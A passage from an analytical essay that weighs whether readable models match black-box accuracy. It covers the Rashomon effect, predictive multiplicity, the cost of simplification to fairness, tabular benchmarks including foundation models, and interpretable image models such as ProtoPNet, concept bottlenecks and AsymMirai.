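They prove the first step for several kinds of noise and the last for decision trees under certain conditions, and they found the same pattern in calculations on 19 datasets. When they reversed up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average. But they describe the link between noise and large Rashomon sets as "mostly supported by experiments". A shallow tree also counts as "good" if it performs nearly as well as the best shallow tree, so a large share of good trees doesn't show that shallow trees match deep ones, and only the check on held-back cases can show that. The theorems therefore don't fully support their conclusion that using black boxes for noisy, high-stakes decisions rests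 on a "false premise" of greater accuracy.

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, limits the claim that simple models can match complex ones to noisy problems. When there is little noise, as in recognizing a chair in a photograph, a complex network can keep improving until it is almost never wrong. But when her team tried to predict manhole fires in New York from noisy repair tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s, complex methods did no better than logistic regression. Breiman believed that accuracy usually required complexity. Rudin thinks the simple models he had in mind were linear formulas and the decision trees that 1980s computers could find, whereas she also includes GAMs and trees found by a full search.

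How noisy a problem is also depends on what the agency records. Deaths in intensive care may look largely random if a model uses only age and blood pressure, and less so if it also uses scans. In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz say they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, but they note that the evidence for simple, accurate models comes from structured data with meaningful variables.

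### When the simple form cannot fit

An example from Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, shows a pattern that no point system can capture. In medical terms, it might concern two drugs that each work alone but cancel each other out:

| Treatment | Patients | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neither drug | 25 | none recover |
| Drug A only | 25 | all recover |
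| Drug B only | 25 | all recover |
| Both drugs | 25 | none recover |

If each drug adds a point toward recovery, patients on both get the highest score, though none of them recover. No other choice of points predicts the outcome correctly for more than 75 of the 100 patients, and a GAM with one curve per drug does no better. Half the patients on drug A recover, and so do half of those not on it, so a model that uses only one drug is no better than guessing. A program that picks variables one at a time would have no basis for picking either drug.

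Noise would narrow this gap but not close it. If chance reversed 40% of the outcomes, the best possible model would be right 60% of the time and the best point system 55%.

Other readable models solve this problem. A rule list can predict no recovery for patients on both drugs, then recovery for those on either, then no recovery for everyone else. A GAM can add a term for the pair of drugs. These remedies fail when many variables interact at once. Suppose an outcome depended on whether an odd number of ten unrelated facts were true, with each true half the time. A model that left out any one fact would do no better than chance, and a tree that used all ten would need 1,024 branches.

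Dawes's rule doesn't cover such reversals, because it requires each variable to be related to the outcome in the same direction whatever the values of the others. Interactions without reversals reduce a simple model's accuracy much less. In one experiment he cites, the researchers gave each ellipse a value by multiplying its size, eccentricity and greyness in pairs and adding the products. Although this formula consisted entirely of interactions, an equally weighted sum of the three measurements had a correlation of 0.97 with the result. Before ruling out a point system, a doctor or caseworker could usefully ask whether any fact raises the risk for some people and lowers it for others.

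### Who loses from simplification

Even a small average loss may fall mainly on one group. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study a selection problem in which members of a disadvantaged group less often have the qualifications that predict success, although group membership itself does not affect success. A simple rule puts people who differ in some respect into one category and gives them all the category's average score. They measure efficiency by the average prospect of success among those selected, and equity by the share who come from the disadvantaged group.

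They prove that some more complex rule always does at least as well on both measures, whatever the number of places, and strictly better on both for some number. An invented example based on their case of a college that stops reading essays shows how:

| Grades | Essay | Chance of graduating | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Good | 90% | 60 | 5 |
| Good | Weak | 20% | 20 | 15 |
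| Weak | Good | 10% | 15 | 20 |
| Weak | Weak | 5% | 5 | 60 |

The college has 50 places and fills them by lottery among the 100 applicants with good grades. On average, 65.5% of those admitted will graduate, and ten will be disadvantaged. Suppose it instead admits the five disadvantaged applicants with good grades and good essays first, then fills the other 45 places by lottery from the remaining 95. On average, the graduation rate rises to 66.8% and the number of disadvantaged students to about 12.

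Ignoring essays also gives the college a reason to look at group membership. Among applicants with good grades, the average chance of graduating is 72.5% for the advantaged and 37.5% for the disadvantaged, because fewer of the disadvantaged have good essays. A college that read the essays would learn nothing more from knowing the group. Kleinberg and Mullainathan cite a field experiment consistent with this, in which racial gaps in callbacks grew after some American jurisdictions stopped employers from asking job applicants about criminal records. A risk score for bail could have the same effect if it left out a fact that distinguishes a low-risk defendant from others in his group.

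The theorem doesn't show that the most accurate model is the fairest. If the college used both grades and essays and ignored group, it would fill all 50 places from the top row. The graduation rate would be 90%, but only about four of the 50 would be disadvantaged, fewer than under the simple rule. The rule that improved both measures favoured disadvantaged applicants over others with identical grades and essays, which the law may forbid when the groups are racial.

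The problem can also affect black boxes. The general version of the theorem covers any score that ignores group membership and gives the same value to people with different prospects. A black box does this when it lacks a relevant variable or smooths over small differences to avoid fitting noise. The theorem is compatible with a large Rashomon set, since the loss from using a simple model can be real but smaller than ε. But mistakes can be unevenly distributed across groups even when the average error is within ε, so an agency would have to check each group separately.

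### Equally good models can disagree about one person

The existence of many good models supports the case for simple ones, but it also weakens the explanations drawn from them. In the example with two drugs, four point systems tie for the best accuracy, and each is wrong about a different row of the table. Every patient therefore gets a wrong prediction from one system and a correct prediction from the other three.

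Marx and colleagues define two measures of such conflict. Ambiguity is the share of people whose prediction would change under at least one competing model. Discrepancy is the largest share whose predictions would change if the agency switched to a single competing model. In the example, ambiguity is 100% and discrepancy is 50%. When competing models could be up to one percentage point less accurate than the best linear model, ambiguity on ProPublica's COMPAS data was 44% and discrepancy was 17%.

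They also prove that discrepancy can't exceed twice the best model's error rate plus ε. If ε is one percentage point, the limit is 11% when the error rate is 5%, and 69% when it is 34%. Noise raises the error rate, so it leaves room for more disagreement between models as well as for simpler models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports ambiguity of up to about 50% among similarly accurate models, but the largest Rashomon sets did not always have the most ambiguity.

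Prison data from Catalonia gave a more reassuring result. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) tested 78 scoring systems of similar accuracy on 1,881 people released in 2019. Two systems picked at random gave the same person the same prediction 91% of the time, and all 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70% of people. Most of the disagreement concerned people close to the cutoff. The researchers required that progress in rehabilitation never raise a person's predicted risk, which may have ruled out some of the models that disagreed most. They also compared only the systems their search had found, whereas Marx and colleagues looked for the model most likely to contradict each prediction.

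The 78 systems could give the same prediction for different reasons, because the points for each fact varied widely among them. All of them might rate a prisoner high risk, but his schooling might count most in one and his age at first offence in another. A black box has the same problem, but a readable model may make its one set of reasons seem more final than it is. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, treats the variety as an opportunity, since an agency can choose among good models for fairness or for how they use each variable.

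Measuring the disagreement need not take much computation. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), small but varied sets of models gave close to the same estimates as a set of about two million decision trees. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) extends the measures from yes-or-no predictions to probabilities, so a doctor could learn that equally good models put a patient's risk between 15% and 40%. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026), such differences are especially large near decision cutoffs and disproportionately affect people from minority groups.

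When good models disagree about a prisoner, Singh and Castillo propose giving him the lowest risk that any of them assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant. Compared with a single scoring system, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly rated as likely to reoffend from 43% to 28%, but it raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%. The principle is harder to apply in child welfare, where the benefit of the doubt could go to the parents or to the child.

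## Accuracy comparisons on records and tables

The theory suggests that readable models should often be as accurate as black boxes on noisy records, but only tests on real data can show how often they are. Good readable models were usually as accurate as the black boxes in common use until about 2025, or only slightly less so. A newer kind of black box has since been more accurate on many datasets, but it is less clear whether this holds for the noisy records that courts, hospitals and welfare agencies keep.

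### A chart without data and a project in New York

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, published a chart of the supposed trade-off when it announced its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme. The chart shows several types of model along a smooth slope, with the more accurate ones harder to explain. Rudin points out that the chart is not based on data. Its axes have no units, and she doubts that a fair experiment could produce it, because it would mean comparing a 1984 decision-tree program with a 2018 neural network.

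Her own counterexample is her team's project on manhole fires and other failures of New York's power grid. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading its models, noticing what looked wrong and correcting the data. This exposed faults in the records and false assumptions about how they were produced. The most accurate models the team found used few variables, which it had developed by repeating this process.

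Rudin concludes that interpretability can improve accuracy rather than reduce it. But she gives no figure for the gain, and the team could also have trained a black box on the corrected data. The project is therefore good evidence that readable models help people build an accurate predictor, but weaker evidence that the final model has to be readable. Most of the comparisons below leave out the step of correcting the data, because they test every method on the same fixed table. They may understate how much a readable model can help a team that acts on what it learns from the model.

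### What one percentage point means

Suppose one model predicts correctly for 84% of 10,000 people and another for 83%. The second makes 100 more mistakes in total (1,700 instead of 1,600), but each model may be right about hundreds of people whom the other gets wrong.

The harm done by those 100 mistakes depends on what kind they are. Suppose a child-welfare agency receives 10,000 reports, and 200 of the children will come to serious harm. A model that flags 150 of these children and 50 others makes 100 mistakes, so it is 99% accurate. A model that flags only 50 of them and 50 others is 98% accurate, as is one that flags nobody. The one-point gap between the first two models means that 100 more endangered children are not investigated. If the second model instead flagged the same 150 children as the first, along with 150 others, it would also be 98% accurate, but the gap would consist of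 100 more unnecessary investigations.

A gap of 0.01 in AUC means that the weaker model puts 100 more of every 10,000 pairs of people in the wrong order. How many decisions this changes depends on the base rate and the agency's cutoff.

### Benchmarks with many datasets

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven types of GAM with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After a wide search for each model's best settings, which took 68,500 runs, they found "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability. A GAM could still perform worse on a particular dataset. The finding also doesn't show how well a five-line point score would do, because a GAM may have a curve for every column in the table.

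Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and her co-authors used a stricter standard of readability, requiring something like a handful of rules or a small linear formula. *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, an INSEAD Knowledge article by one of the team, reports that they compared such models with black boxes on nearly 100 datasets. On almost 70% of them, a readable model could replace the black box "without sacrificing accuracy".

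That leaves about 30 datasets on which the black box was better, and the article doesn't say by how much. The team's journal paper, *The Non-Linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility*, is less favourable to readable models, reporting a trade-off on 69% of the datasets, usually small but very large in a few cases. The two accounts are compatible only if "without sacrificing accuracy" allows for a small loss. The few large losses matter most to a hospital or court, which has to try both kinds of model on its own data to find out whether it would face one.

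Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, ran a larger benchmark that compared sixteen interpretable methods with each other on 216 datasets. Their results don't measure how much accuracy a black box would add, but they do help with choosing an interpretable model. When the task was to predict a number, such as a price, EBMs and a method that searches for short mathematical formulas were consistently the best. When the task was to predict which of two outcomes would occur, as most risk scores do, no method was reliably the best, and the characteristics of a dataset were little help in predicting which would be. An agency that tries one interpretable method and finds it inaccurate should therefore try several others before turning to a black box.

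Billa and colleagues also dropped columns with more than 30% of their values missing, and then every row that still had a gap. Few agencies or hospitals have records that complete. Missing values also often carry information, as they did for the intensive-care patients whose doctors hadn't measured their PF ratio.

A much smaller comparison shows how large the loss can be. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, tested logistic regression, decision trees and XGBoost on seven public datasets. XGBoost is a popular program for boosted trees. Like an EBM, it adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors, but it lets a single tree use many variables. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well a model finds the cases of each outcome without false alarms, averaged over the outcomes.

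| What the model predicts | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit risk | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| High or low income | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Whether a bank customer leaves | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Spam | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Phase of a hand gesture | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Type of forest | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Rating of a car | 0.36 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

On credit risk, logistic regression comes within 0.02 of the black box, but on car ratings it fails completely. This difference fits the theory about noise. Whether someone repays a loan depends on many events that banks don't record, whereas the car ratings follow fixed rules, so a model that can represent those rules will be right nearly every time. A decision tree can represent them, and it recovers most of the loss. On the bank-customer data, logistic regression lost 0.15 and the tree only 0.02, which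 also shows that interpretable models shouldn't be judged as a single group.

### Rearrest, illness and children's lives

Results from their own fields should carry more weight with judges and doctors than results on cars and spam. Rudin reports that in Broward County the three-rule CORELS list matches COMPAS in overall accuracy and in how often it makes each kind of mistake. She adds that interpretable and standard machine-learning methods have been about equally accurate across many definitions of reoffending and types of crime.

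Julia Dressel and Hany Farid used even less information in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), the article that provoked equivant's response about its "six inputs". They fitted a logistic regression that used only a person's age and number of previous convictions. Its predictions were correct for 66.8% of defendants, compared with 65.4% for COMPAS.

The comparison slightly favored Dressel and Farid's model because they fitted it to Broward County defendants, while the county used COMPAS as supplied. COMPAS is also a weighted sum designed by experts, so matching its accuracy doesn't prove that two variables can match the best possible black box. A better test is their more flexible model, which used seven variables and was right 65.2% of the time. If the records had contained complicated patterns that predicted rearrest, this model should have found some of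 them.

In medicine, Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning for predicting a diagnosis or the course of an illness. They grouped the 282 comparisons by how well the researchers had tested their models. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, the two methods performed equally well on average. In the other 137, machine learning appeared to do better, by enough to raise an AUC of 0.75 to about 0.81.

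The apparent advantage of machine learning therefore came from the weaker studies. A typical fault is to choose a flexible model's settings using the same patients later used to test it, which makes the model look better than it will be on new patients. The average difference of zero has a margin of error of about 0.03 in AUC either way. Half of the studies had 1,250 patients or fewer, too few for a flexible model to show much of an advantage. Not everyone can read a logistic regression correctly, as the French trauma doctors who misread one showed.

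*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a much larger comparison, used 88,413 held-out respondents to test models that screen for cardiovascular disease from survey answers. The EBM scored 0.8430, CatBoost's boosted trees 0.8439, and TabICL, a large pre-trained neural network, 0.8440. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat differences under 0.005 as negligible, and the EBM was within that margin of every competitor.

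The study traces high reported accuracy in this field to target leakage, which occurs when a model's inputs reveal the outcome it is supposed to predict. For example, the answer to a question about heart medication would reveal that a doctor had already diagnosed heart disease. A hospital comparing two published accuracy figures should check for leakage before attributing the difference to the type of model.

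For caseworkers, the closest evidence is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). The organizers gave 160 teams data from a long-running American study of families, many with unmarried parents. The data covered about 4,200 families from a child's birth to age nine, with almost 13,000 variables. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades, the family's material hardship and whether it had been evicted.

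Salganik and colleagues scored the predictions by R², which is 0 for a model no better than guessing the average for everyone and 1 for a perfect model. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A regression with four variables did nearly as well. Three of the variables described the mother at the child's birth (her education, marital status, and race or ethnicity), and the fourth was usually the same outcome measured at age nine.

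The result supports simple models in child welfare, but mainly because no model predicted well. With an R² of 0.05, a caseworker has little reason to rely on either a simple or a complex model. The teams also had data on only about half of the families to learn from, a small sample for so many variables. A county with linked records on hundreds of thousands of people might find patterns that the teams could not.

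### Tabular foundation models

Much of this evidence is older than the strongest black boxes, which include tabular foundation models. These are large neural networks trained in advance, typically on millions of artificial tables. A hospital can give such a model a table of past patients with known outcomes, along with the new patient's data, and it predicts the new patient's outcome in a single pass, without further training.

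*TabArena* (2025) introduced a running leaderboard of methods for tabular data. At launch, tuned boosted trees and tuned conventional neural networks ranked above the foundation models TabPFNv2 and TabICL. By the end of October 2026, when *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 99 entries on the same 51 datasets, foundation models held all of the top ten places.

The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as chess does, and gives a random forest with standard settings 1,000 points. A lead of 400 points means winning about 91% of comparisons (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). A method's rating depends on its competitors. LightGBM, another program for boosted trees, fell from 1,532 to 1,411 between the two leaderboards, but its predictions may not have become any worse.

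A rating shows how often one method beats another, but not by how much. The table below lists ratings from Cheng and colleagues for the 38 datasets where the task is to predict a category, with a rough translation into practical terms. The translation starts from a hypothetical dataset on which the EBM has an AUC of 0.80 and applies the leaderboard's average relative differences in error. It also assumes that 1,000 of 10,000 people will have the outcome, that the agency accepts 900 false alarms, and that risk scores follow bell curves.

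| Method | Rating | AUC | People correctly flagged, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1,070 | 0.77 | 410 |
| Random forest | 1,185 | 0.79 | 450 |
| EBM | 1,302 | 0.80 | 460 |
| LightGBM | 1,416 | 0.81 | 480 |
| LimiX-2 (foundation model) | 1,929 | 0.84 | 540 |

The readable EBM beats the random forest, a black box that many analysts still use. Boosted trees find about 20 more people than the EBM, and the best foundation model finds about 80 more. If the outcome were a preventable death, few hospitals would give up those 80 extra correct warnings without a good reason.

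However, these averages cover all kinds of datasets, and the gains are probably smaller on noisy ones. In the cardiovascular study, TabICL scored only 0.001 higher than the EBM. TabICL is an early foundation model, and newer ones such as LimiX-2 might do better. Until someone tests them on records of rearrest or child neglect, we can only guess how large their advantage would be there.

Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, give the plainest evidence of a trade-off. They measured accuracy on four collections of datasets, using a newer version of TabICL:

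| Collection | Datasets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

Averaged over all the datasets, the EBM is 1.1 points behind CatBoost and 3.5 points behind TabICLv2, or 350 more mistakes per 10,000 cases than TabICLv2. Logistic regression is five points behind the EBM. Eisenberg and colleagues let each model learn from at most 1,600 rows, which probably favours TabICLv2 because it has already learned from other tables. The gap might be smaller for a state prison system with 100,000 past cases.

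### Why the answers differ

The result depends heavily on the choice of datasets. In the table above, the EBM trails TabICLv2 by 5.1 points on TALENT but by only 1.4 on BeyondArena, where it slightly beats CatBoost. Some BeyondArena tests resemble an agency's situation when it buys a model, such as predicting for a hospital that contributed no training data or for a period later than the training data cover. In *TabPFN-3.5*, a report on Prior Labs' foundation model, Jäger, Erickson and colleagues (2026) found that carefully tuned conventional neural networks still did best on these two kinds of test. This was partly because the datasets were large, and the foundation model did equally well once the largest were removed.

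Tuning can even reverse the order. With standard settings, the EBM has a rating of 1,245 for predicting categories, ahead of XGBoost at 1,225 and LightGBM at 1,185. After researchers search for better settings and average several versions of each model, the EBM rises to 1,302, but XGBoost reaches 1,365 and LightGBM 1,416. An analyst who tested only the standard settings could therefore conclude that the readable model is more accurate than the other two.

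Averaging also makes a model harder to read, which the ratings don't measure. *Position* (2026), a critique of claims to record-breaking performance, describes averaging as essential for showing what a method can achieve. But a doctor who wants to read one set of curves can't easily use an average of many models. The best single EBM has a rating of 1,268, so part of the EBM's official score comes from averaging.

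The apparent size of an accuracy gap also depends on how it is measured. TabArena measures how much lower the best method's error is as a percentage of the other method's error. Cutting the error from 0.30 to 0.20 therefore counts as the same one-third improvement as cutting it from 0.003 to 0.002, a change few people would notice. Jäger and colleagues traced most of a gap between their model and a rival to two datasets, on contaminated hazelnut spread and Polish bankruptcies, where the AUC was already above 0.997.

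The accuracy gap also depends on the type of prediction. LightGBM's lead over the EBM means that it should win about 66% of comparisons when predicting categories and about 89% when predicting numbers, such as the length of a hospital stay. A welfare agency should therefore expect to lose more accuracy by using an EBM to predict the cost of a case than by using one to predict whether a child will enter care.

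### How much a person has to read

The accuracy of an "interpretable" model also depends on how strictly its makers define the word. Some researchers now try to keep the accuracy of a foundation model while making part of it readable. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (Miftachov, Charron and Valentin, 2026) describes KernelICL, a model built from TabICL. Each of its predictions is a weighted average of past outcomes, with more weight given to cases that resemble the new one. If past patients who had diabetes carry 70% of the weight, the new patient's predicted risk of diabetes is 70%.

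Across 55 datasets, KernelICL averaged 82.87% accuracy and the full version of TabICL averaged 83.33%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both beat the boosted-tree models CatBoost (81.47%) and XGBoost (80.99%), although Miftachov and colleagues ran those with standard settings.

A doctor can see which past patients counted toward the prediction and how much. But the weight is typically spread as widely as if 29% of all past cases counted equally. A doctor would have to look through about 140 records for a diabetes dataset with 491 past patients, and 2,900 for a hospital with 10,000. Limiting the model to the five most similar cases makes its predictions practical to check but lowers accuracy to 81.28%. This version makes about 205 more mistakes per 10,000 predictions than TabICL, several times the 46 in the main comparison. It is still about as accurate as the boosted trees.

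KernelICL doesn't show why the network considers two patients similar. It represents each patient as 512 numbers, and nobody can say what most of them mean. In the diabetes data, the patients it chose as similar were reassuringly close to the new one in blood glucose and body mass index, the main known risk factors. Miftachov and colleagues say clinicians still need to check whether this reflects real causes. A defendant who learned that he resembled five men who were later rearrested couldn't dispute the resemblance without knowing how the network had measured it.

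Eisenberg and colleagues use a foundation model differently, in a system that finds up to 400 past cases similar to the new one and fits a linear formula for that person alone. Its accuracy is 1.1 points lower than TabICLv2's, or 110 more mistakes per 10,000 cases. The weights in the formula add up exactly to the person's score, but they don't show how each fact influenced the choice of similar cases, so a fact with a weight of zero may still have changed the prediction. A faster version gave every fact a weight of zero in 44% of the real cases tested, which left the user with no reasons for the prediction. Two defendants could also receive different weights for the same prior arrest, which a court might find hard to defend.

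Other foundation models are designed to be readable in a more familiar way. Miftachov and colleagues mention GAMformer, which produces the curves of a GAM in a single pass. Its users would read the same graphs as with an EBM and wouldn't need to know anything about the network that generated them.

Elhadri and colleagues call their system, XNNTAB, fully interpretable because it adds up weighted rules, each with one to three conditions. A prediction uses on average about 3 rules for spam, 19 for credit risk and 115 for forest type. Few loan officers would work through 19 rules for every applicant, and on credit risk XNNTAB scored no higher than plain logistic regression (0.700 against 0.701).

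## Accuracy comparisons on images, signals and text

On images, neural networks designed to be interpretable have come close to black boxes in accuracy, but a person can follow only part of their calculation. Large language models have diagnosed written medical cases far more accurately than physicians working alone, and no known interpretable model matches them.

Unlike a column in a table, a pixel means nothing by itself, because the same position may show a beak in one photograph and sky in the next. The same is true of a single reading from a heart trace. A small colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and nobody would learn anything from a list of their weights. Rudin and colleagues call such inputs "raw" data and accept that neural networks have an advantage on them, but maintain that interpretable neural networks can handle these tasks "without losing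 accuracy".

Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, take the more common view that more accurate models tend to be less explainable. They add that very simple models can compete on simpler problems, so the two sides disagree mainly about difficult inputs such as images.

One solution is to have a person turn the raw signal into meaningful columns. For the 2HELPS2B seizure score, a specialist does this by reading the EEG. That takes time, and the score can't use warning signs in the waveform that specialists haven't named. Researchers have tried to automate the specialist's step for images while keeping the later steps readable.

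### Networks that compare images with examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, built a network called ProtoPNet that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with parts of earlier photographs. It works in four steps:

1. An ordinary image network reduces the photograph to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, with a list of at least 128 numbers describing each cell.
2. ProtoPNet compares every cell with 2,000 stored examples, or prototypes, ten for each of 200 species. Each prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of one training photograph.
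3. For each prototype, it keeps only the score of the best-matching cell.
4. It multiplies these scores by weights and adds them up for each species, and the species with the highest total wins.

The score in the third step is

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where d is the distance between the two lists of numbers and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the score finite when the match is perfect. In one example, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against the head of another clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 against the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

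At the start of training, a species' own prototypes have a weight of 1 and all others have a weight of −0.5. With those weights, the clay-colored sparrow would score 3.23 points (3.95 − 0.72) from the two heads alone, and the Brewer's sparrow would score −0.53 (1.45 − 1.98). The program adjusts the weights at the end of training.

During training, the program also replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a photograph of the same species, so the picture the user sees is the one used in the calculation. A post hoc method might instead pick a similar-looking picture that played no part in the calculation.

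Chen and colleagues report that ProtoPNet is about as accurate as the same kind of network without prototypes. To match some of the best image networks, they had to combine several ProtoPNets, which leaves the user with several sets of 2,000 prototypes. They also cropped each photograph to the bird, which made the task easier for every model.

The user can see that the network matched two birds' heads but not why. The match might rest on colour, stripes or the shape of the beak. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several patches for each prototype, so that a user might notice that they are all the same shade of blue, and reports comparable accuracy. The user still has to guess what the patches have in common, and a radiologist comparing two tumours could easily guess wrong.

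### Networks that name the findings first

A concept bottleneck model first predicts findings that a specialist would recognize, and then predicts the diagnosis from those findings alone:

image → named findings → diagnosis

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) tested this design on 36,369 knee X-rays. The first part of the model estimated ten findings, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, and the second part used them to grade the severity of arthritis. They also tested the design on photographs of the same 200 bird species, using 112 features such as wing colour.

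They trained the two parts in different ways. One way is to train the first part on the findings and then train the second part on its output. Another is to train both together and minimize

error in the diagnosis + λ × error in the findings

where λ sets how much the findings matter. A low λ lets the network bend the meaning of a finding if that improves the diagnosis.

| Model | Knee X-rays: typical error, in grades | Birds: wrong species |
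|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Bottleneck, both parts trained together | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Bottleneck, findings trained first | 0.418 | 24.3% |

On the X-rays, the bottleneck was slightly more accurate than the black box. But radiologists use these same findings to assign the grade, so the researchers had built most of the grading method into the model. A bottleneck could lose much more accuracy on an outcome for which nobody has a complete list of relevant findings. On the bird photographs, the better bottleneck made 240 more mistakes per 10,000 than the standard network. Rudin and her co-authors cite this research as evidence that interpretable networks don't sacrifice accuracy, but the X-ray result supports that claim better than the bird result does.

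The main benefit is that a doctor can correct the model. If she sees that it has mistaken a speck on the film for a bone spur, she can change that finding and get a new grade. When Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections, the bottleneck model became substantially more accurate than the standard network. However, they simulated only correct changes, and real doctors would make some mistakes.

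She can see the ten findings and test what happens when she changes one. The first part of the model, which turns pixels into findings, is an ordinary, opaque image network for both the birds and the knees. The second part is a weighted sum for the birds and another small neural network for the knees.

The network can also name a finding correctly for the wrong reason. In the bird data, the researchers labelled every crow as black-winged if most crows were, whatever each photograph showed. A network could therefore learn to recognize a crow first and report black wings because crows usually have them. The user would wrongly think that it had identified the crow by its wings. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which uses the same X-rays and birds, warns that results depend heavily on λ. For the birds, λ was 0.01, so an error on one feature counted only a hundredth as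 much as an equal error on the species.

Labeling also takes a lot of work, since ten findings on each of 36,369 X-rays makes more than 360,000 labels. The knee bottleneck model offsets some of that work because it needed far fewer X-rays than the standard network to reach the same accuracy.

### Predicting breast cancer from mammograms

Mirai is a black-box network that predicts a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next one to five years from four mammogram images, two of each breast. Donnelly, Moffett, Rudin and colleagues (2024) built a more interpretable version called AsymMirai.

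When researchers replaced the images of one breast with mirror images of the other, Mirai always predicted a low risk, even for women with lesions that needed attention. Mirai therefore relies on differences between the two breasts.

AsymMirai uses only those differences. It passes the four images through the same image network as Mirai, then compares the left and right breasts location by location. For each of the two camera angles, it finds the area where the breasts differ most, then averages the two differences to get the risk score. The screen shows a heat map of the differences with a red box around the largest. Donnelly and colleagues compared the two models on women screened between 2013 and 2020, with 16,314 women in the one-year test and 5,419 in the five-year test.

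| Cancer within | AUC of AsymMirai | AUC of Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 2 years | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| 3 years | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 4 years | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| 5 years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The one-year figures are less informative because some of these cancers were probably already present, and neither model is meant for diagnosis.

The researchers call the loss of accuracy slight, but a gap of 0.05 means that AsymMirai puts 500 more of every 10,000 pairs of women in the wrong order. The gap is also nearly as large as the advantage over a standard clinical risk model, Tyrer-Cuzick, that makes Mirai attractive. *AI image analysis as the basis for risk-stratified screening* reports five-year AUCs of 0.67 for Mirai and 0.61 for Tyrer-Cuzick in another group of women. If AsymMirai lost 0.05 there too, it would do little better than the clinical model.

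The loss in accuracy also varied between groups. Five-year AUC fell from 0.68 to 0.61 among African American women and from 0.74 to 0.70 among white women, but hardly changed among women under 50. Donnelly and colleagues trace the lower accuracy for African American women to the image network that both models share, because less than 4% of its training data came from African American patients. That explains why both models do worse for these women, but not why the simpler model loses more accuracy for them. The groups are small, so chance may have played a part.

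#### How much of each model a radiologist can read

Mirai shows a radiologist only a number. AsymMirai also shows her where the biggest difference is, and she knows the rule that a bigger difference means a higher risk. Rudin's objection to saliency maps therefore applies only partly to AsymMirai. But the radiologist still can't tell whether the difference is in density, texture or something else, because the shared image network computes it.

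AsymMirai's box can help a radiologist spot some false alarms. The model gave a 73-year-old woman a high risk score partly because one of her images was badly positioned. A radiologist who saw the box could suspect this and discount the score. Mirai also rated her risk too high, at the 84th percentile, but gave no indication why. In another case, AsymMirai overrated the risk of a woman with breast implants because one image left out an implant. Mirai didn't make this mistake, though it was easy to see in AsymMirai's case.

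The box may also show when to trust the score. For 183 women whose box stayed in nearly the same place between screenings, AsymMirai's three-year AUC was 0.92. The researchers found this group by analysing the results afterwards, and the five-year analysis includes only 59 women, five of whom developed cancer. A hospital would need to see the pattern repeated in new patients and to know how well Mirai performs for the same women.

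AsymMirai only partly explains Mirai. Its scores account for just under half of the variation in Mirai's scores, and when the two models disagree, nobody can say what other information Mirai used.

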